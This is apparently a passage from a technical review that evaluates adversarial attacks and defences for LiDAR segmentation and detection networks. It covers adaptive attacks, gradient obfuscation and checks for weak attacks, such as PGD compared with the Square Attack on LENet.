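LENet's clean IoU was 0.647 on SemanticKITTI and 0.527 on SemanticPOSS. DU-AP restores 69% to 74% of the lost IoU on SemanticKITTI and 57% to 59% on SemanticPOSS, so Gkillas and colleagues' claim that it restores over 60% at every budget holds only for SemanticKITTI. They report no result for DU-AP on clean scans, so its effect on IoU when there is no attack is unknown.

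The averages also hide differences between classes. At ε = 6 on SemanticPOSS, DU-AP raised the IoU for trash from 0.016 to 0.304, while retraining reached only 0.122. For cars, retraining raised the IoU from 0.417 to 0.671, compared with 0.547 for DU-AP, so a carmaker might reasonably prefer retraining despite its lower average.

Gkillas and colleagues also ran DU-AP on a demonstration vehicle with a 16-channel LiDAR and an embedded Nvidia computer. They had no true labels for this drive, so they used LENet's predictions on the clean scans as the reference, which makes the clean IoU 1. An attack with ε = 1 lowered the IoU to 0.437, and DU-AP raised it to 0.541, recovering only 18% of the loss. At ε = 3 it recovered 11%. LENet was trained on data from a 64-beam sensor and none from this one, which probably made it harder to protect.

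### Attacks that take the defence into account

Suppose a defence D changes the scan before the network f reads it. An attacker who ignores the defence maximises the loss of f alone. One who knows about it maximises the loss of the whole system:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(D(p+\delta,\; r)),\; y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon .$$

An adaptive attack takes the defence, D, into account when computing the gradient. If D is smooth, the gradient passes back through it. If D rounds or discards points, the attacker can use a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If D is random, the attacker can average the gradient over several random draws. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the defence, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay safe even if everything about it except the key is public.

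Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their detectors, and the results differed greatly. The table gives the share of clean mAP kept under PGD at 10 cm, first as an average over all eight detectors and then for PointPillars alone.

| Change to the scan | Average, ordinary attack | Average, adaptive attack | PointPillars, ordinary attack | PointPillars, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
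| None | 47.3% | 47.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Rotation by 22.5 degrees | 59.9% | 47.8% | 59.5% | 7.7% |
| Mirror image | 57.4% | 47.1% | 41.7% | 8.6% |
| Enlargement by 2.5% | 54.1% | 47.5% | 52.1% | 7.7% |
| Discarding 5% of points at random | 51.7% | 47.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Random noise | 48.5% | 45.9% | 14.1% | 6.8% |
| Rounding to the nearest centimetre | 48.0% | 47.6% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Removing outliers from clusters | 47.8% | 44.2% | 9.4% | 7.1% |

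Rotating the scan protects PointPillars very well against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but almost none of the benefit remains once the attacker computes the perturbation on the rotated scan. Rotation evidently disrupts one particular perturbation without making harmful ones harder to find. Removing outliers left the detectors slightly worse off than having no defence.

The other defences had weaker tests. Gkillas and colleagues define their attack on the segmentation network alone and describe no attack through DU-AP. Their numbers therefore measure how well DU-AP cleans perturbations computed against an unprotected LENet. An adaptive attack would be easy to run, because DU-AP consists of convolutions and other differentiable operations and is tiny compared with LENet. A tester could even run one in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, from the same group, without new attack code, by putting the purifier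 in the service that returns the gradients.

Adversarial training, by contrast, adds no separate step for the attacker to account for, so the adaptive test is to attack the retrained network using its own gradients. Zhang and colleagues and Gkillas and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations after retraining. Recomputing can matter a lot. In Liu and colleagues' tests, perturbations that had fooled an ordinary PointNet fooled the adversarially trained one only about 12% of the time, whereas a direct ten-step attack on it succeeded on 37.1% of clouds.

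### A defence that only hides the gradient

In *The art of defense*, Zhang and colleagues propose IT-Defense, which shuffles a cloud's points before classification. In their tests on PointNet, the success rate of targeted BIM fell from 98.87% to 0.49%, with no loss of clean accuracy. But PointNet gives the same scores whatever the order of its points, so shuffling cannot change whether a given cloud fools it.

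The shuffling works by causing the attacker to apply gradients to the wrong points. Suppose the defence moves point 1 to row 700. The gradient in row 1 then belongs to another point, but the attacker applies it to point 1. The printed formula takes the gradient with respect to the shuffled cloud, which is consistent with this mistake. If the attacker included the shuffling in the differentiated code, automatic differentiation would match each gradient to the correct point.

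Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that averages the gradient over up to 100 random orders, and it succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Averaging mismatched gradients is a particularly poor strategy, because every point ends up with roughly the same average gradient and the whole object slides in one direction. An attacker can instead attack an unshuffled copy of the network. This doesn't require guessing the right order among 1,024! possibilities, which Zhang and colleagues argue an attacker has almost no chance of doing. They concede that perturbations made on the original network transfer well to the defended one, which undermines their claim of robustness.

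Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image models from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker even though inputs that fool the model still exist. The paper's adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three forms of gradient obfuscation. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because a step isn't differentiable. Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the network or its input. Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence runs many rounds of computation in sequence. Sorting points into voxels can have an effect similar to shattered gradients, even though it wasn't designed as a defence.

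### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues also described how defences with obfuscated gradients typically behave under attack, and today's checks for weak attacks grew out of that work. The best possible attack never does less damage when its budget grows, and it never does less damage with full access to the network than without it. If a result breaks either rule, a stronger attack exists than the one tested.

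| Sign | Example from LiDAR research |
|---|---|
| A gradient-free attack does more damage | LENet on SemanticKITTI fell to 38.3% mIoU under PGD and 19.5% under the Square Attack |
| One step does more damage than many | PDV kept 59.4% of its mAP after a one-step attack and 61.6% after PGD |
| A larger budget adds little or does less damage | LENet on SemanticPOSS fell to 29.1% mIoU at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and to 28.8% at 0.5 |
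| Transferred perturbations beat direct ones | Voxel-RCNN kept 80.2% of its mAP against its own gradients and 54.6% against perturbations from a network trained on Waymo |

The segmentation experiments by Mahima and colleagues show the last sign too, since perturbations from PointNet hurt MinkUNet more than its own gradients did.

The budget check also identifies weak injection attacks. When *LiDAR-SHIELD* added 300 points to KITTI scans, SECOND kept 65.3% of its mAP if each point could move up to 0.5 m, and 71.1% if the limit was 0.7 m. The paper suggests that the larger budget moves the added points away from the most influential regions. That may be true, but a good attack would have kept them there, because the 0.7 m limit also allows every move within 0.5 m.

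A related check is to make the budget unrealistically large. If the attacker can move every point by several metres, mIoU should fall close to zero, and a failure to do so points to a broken gradient. The check doesn't measure safety, because the true labels mean little once points have moved that far. The largest budget that Mahima and colleagues tested, 0.09, is too small for this purpose.

Testers should also check whether more steps or restarts lower mIoU further. A small further drop is normal, so they should plot mIoU against the number of steps to see how quickly it is still falling. If the drop is still steep at 40 steps, the 40-step result reflects the step limit more than the network's robustness. None of the LiDAR studies discussed here reports such a curve. Passing all these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong, because every attack in a comparison may miss the same weakness.

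### PGD against the Square Attack on LENet

*LiDAR-SHIELD* attacked the range image of LENet, a segmentation network, with PGD and with the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Both attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.3. PGD lowered LENet's mIoU from 64.7% to 38.3% (a robustness score of 0.59), while the Square Attack lowered it to 19.5% (a score of 0.30).

The Square Attack is a random search. It changes the values in a randomly chosen square of the image, runs the network and keeps the change if the network does worse. In its standard form, it changes each value by the full amount the budget allows. *LiDAR-SHIELD* allowed it 1,000 queries per scan.

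PGD started from the clean image and took 40 steps of ε/40. These steps add up to the full budget ε only if the gradient's sign never changes, and starting from the clean image limited the attack to one attempt.

Unused budget may not explain the whole gap. At a budget of 0.5, a pixel needs only 32 of its 40 steps in the same direction to move by 0.3, yet PGD left LENet with 34.7% mIoU. Either the gradients changed sign very often or PGD was also moving pixels in the wrong directions. Rounding during the projection can't be the cause, because both attacks started from the finished range image.

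Before concluding that PGD was too weak, a tester should rule out differences between its set-up and the Square Attack's. Both attacks should have used the same scans, changed the same input channels and treated empty pixels, where no echo returned, in the same way. The largest change in the saved images should be 0.3 for both. If the Square Attack used a different measure of damage from PGD's segmentation loss, that difference could explain some of its lead. Large blocks of shifted pixels may also be harmful in themselves, which the tester can check by applying random squares without a search.

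The attacks also used different amounts of computation. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, PGD's 40 steps take as long as 120 queries, about an eighth of what the Square Attack used. A fairer comparison would give PGD around 330 steps, a larger step size and several random starts. Starting PGD from the Square Attack's final image would also help. If the loss then rises further, LENet's gradients are usable and the original PGD attack had got stuck. If it doesn't, the image may already be near a local maximum, or the gradients may be misleading.

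*LiDAR-SHIELD* doesn't comment on the gap. It presents the Square Attack's result as confirmation that LENet is vulnerable even without gradient access, and says that white-box attacks establish "an upper bound on adversarial risk". Its results contradict the upper-bound claim if the two budgets match, because an attacker with full access could also use the Square Attack. LENet's worst-case mIoU at 0.3 would then be at most 19.5%.

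The doubt extends to the framework's other segmentation results, since all the white-box attacks used the same number of steps and step-size rule. It also affects DU-AP, because Gkillas and colleagues reported the same L2 results for the unprotected LENet and so probably used the same attack. Running the Square Attack on LENet with DU-AP would be a useful next test. That attack needs only the system's outputs, so it would work even if the purifier distorted the gradient.
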